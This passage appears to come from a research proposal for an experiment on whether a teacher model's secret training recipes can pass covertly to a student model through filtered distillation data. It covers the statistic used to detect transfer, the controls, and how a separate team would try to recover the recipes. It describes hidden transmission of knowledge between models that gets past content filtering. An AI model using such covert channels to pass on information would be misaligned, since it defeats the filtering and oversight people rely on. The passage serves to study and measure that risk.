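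G = log[p_B(v) / p_B(u)] − log[p_B′(v) / p_B′(u)]

If nothing about the recipes had passed, G would average about zero. Training on machine-learning documents might change both students in other ways, but those changes would largely cancel out. If G varied between recipes with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 1,000 recipes would have a standard error of about 0.03. An average of 0.1 would be clearly detectable, though it means the odds of v over u are only about 10% higher in B than in B′. The researchers would also need several pairs of teachers and students, because results vary so much between training runs.

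The experiment should cover soft labels and sampled text, LoRA and full fine-tuning, and datasets from ten thousand to ten million responses. Students with a different base model from their teacher's would show how much the shared weights matter. Students trained on unfiltered responses would show how much the teachers' responses reveal openly. Each teacher should also learn a skill known to pass from teacher to student, such as letter counting. If the students did not learn that skill, their failure to learn the recipes would be only weak evidence that recipes cannot pass this way.

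A separate team would then try to recover the recipes without seeing the list. It could write the opening words of B's replies, have B write the user's messages, compare B's weights with the base model's, and run SALVE on the training data. Its guesses from B would have to match A's versions more often than its guesses from B′ did. A recovered recipe might still be too incomplete to use. To test this, the researchers could base some recipes on a simulated training task whose best settings they had chosen at random, and see whether B found good settings in fewer attempts than B′ did.

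If G rose for settings when B had trained only on filtered text, exact secrets could pass from one model to another. If it rose only for ideas and findings, a laboratory would mainly have to worry about revealing which directions are promising. If letter counting passed but G stayed near zero for every part of the recipes, even with ten million responses and soft labels, plain disclosure would be the main danger.
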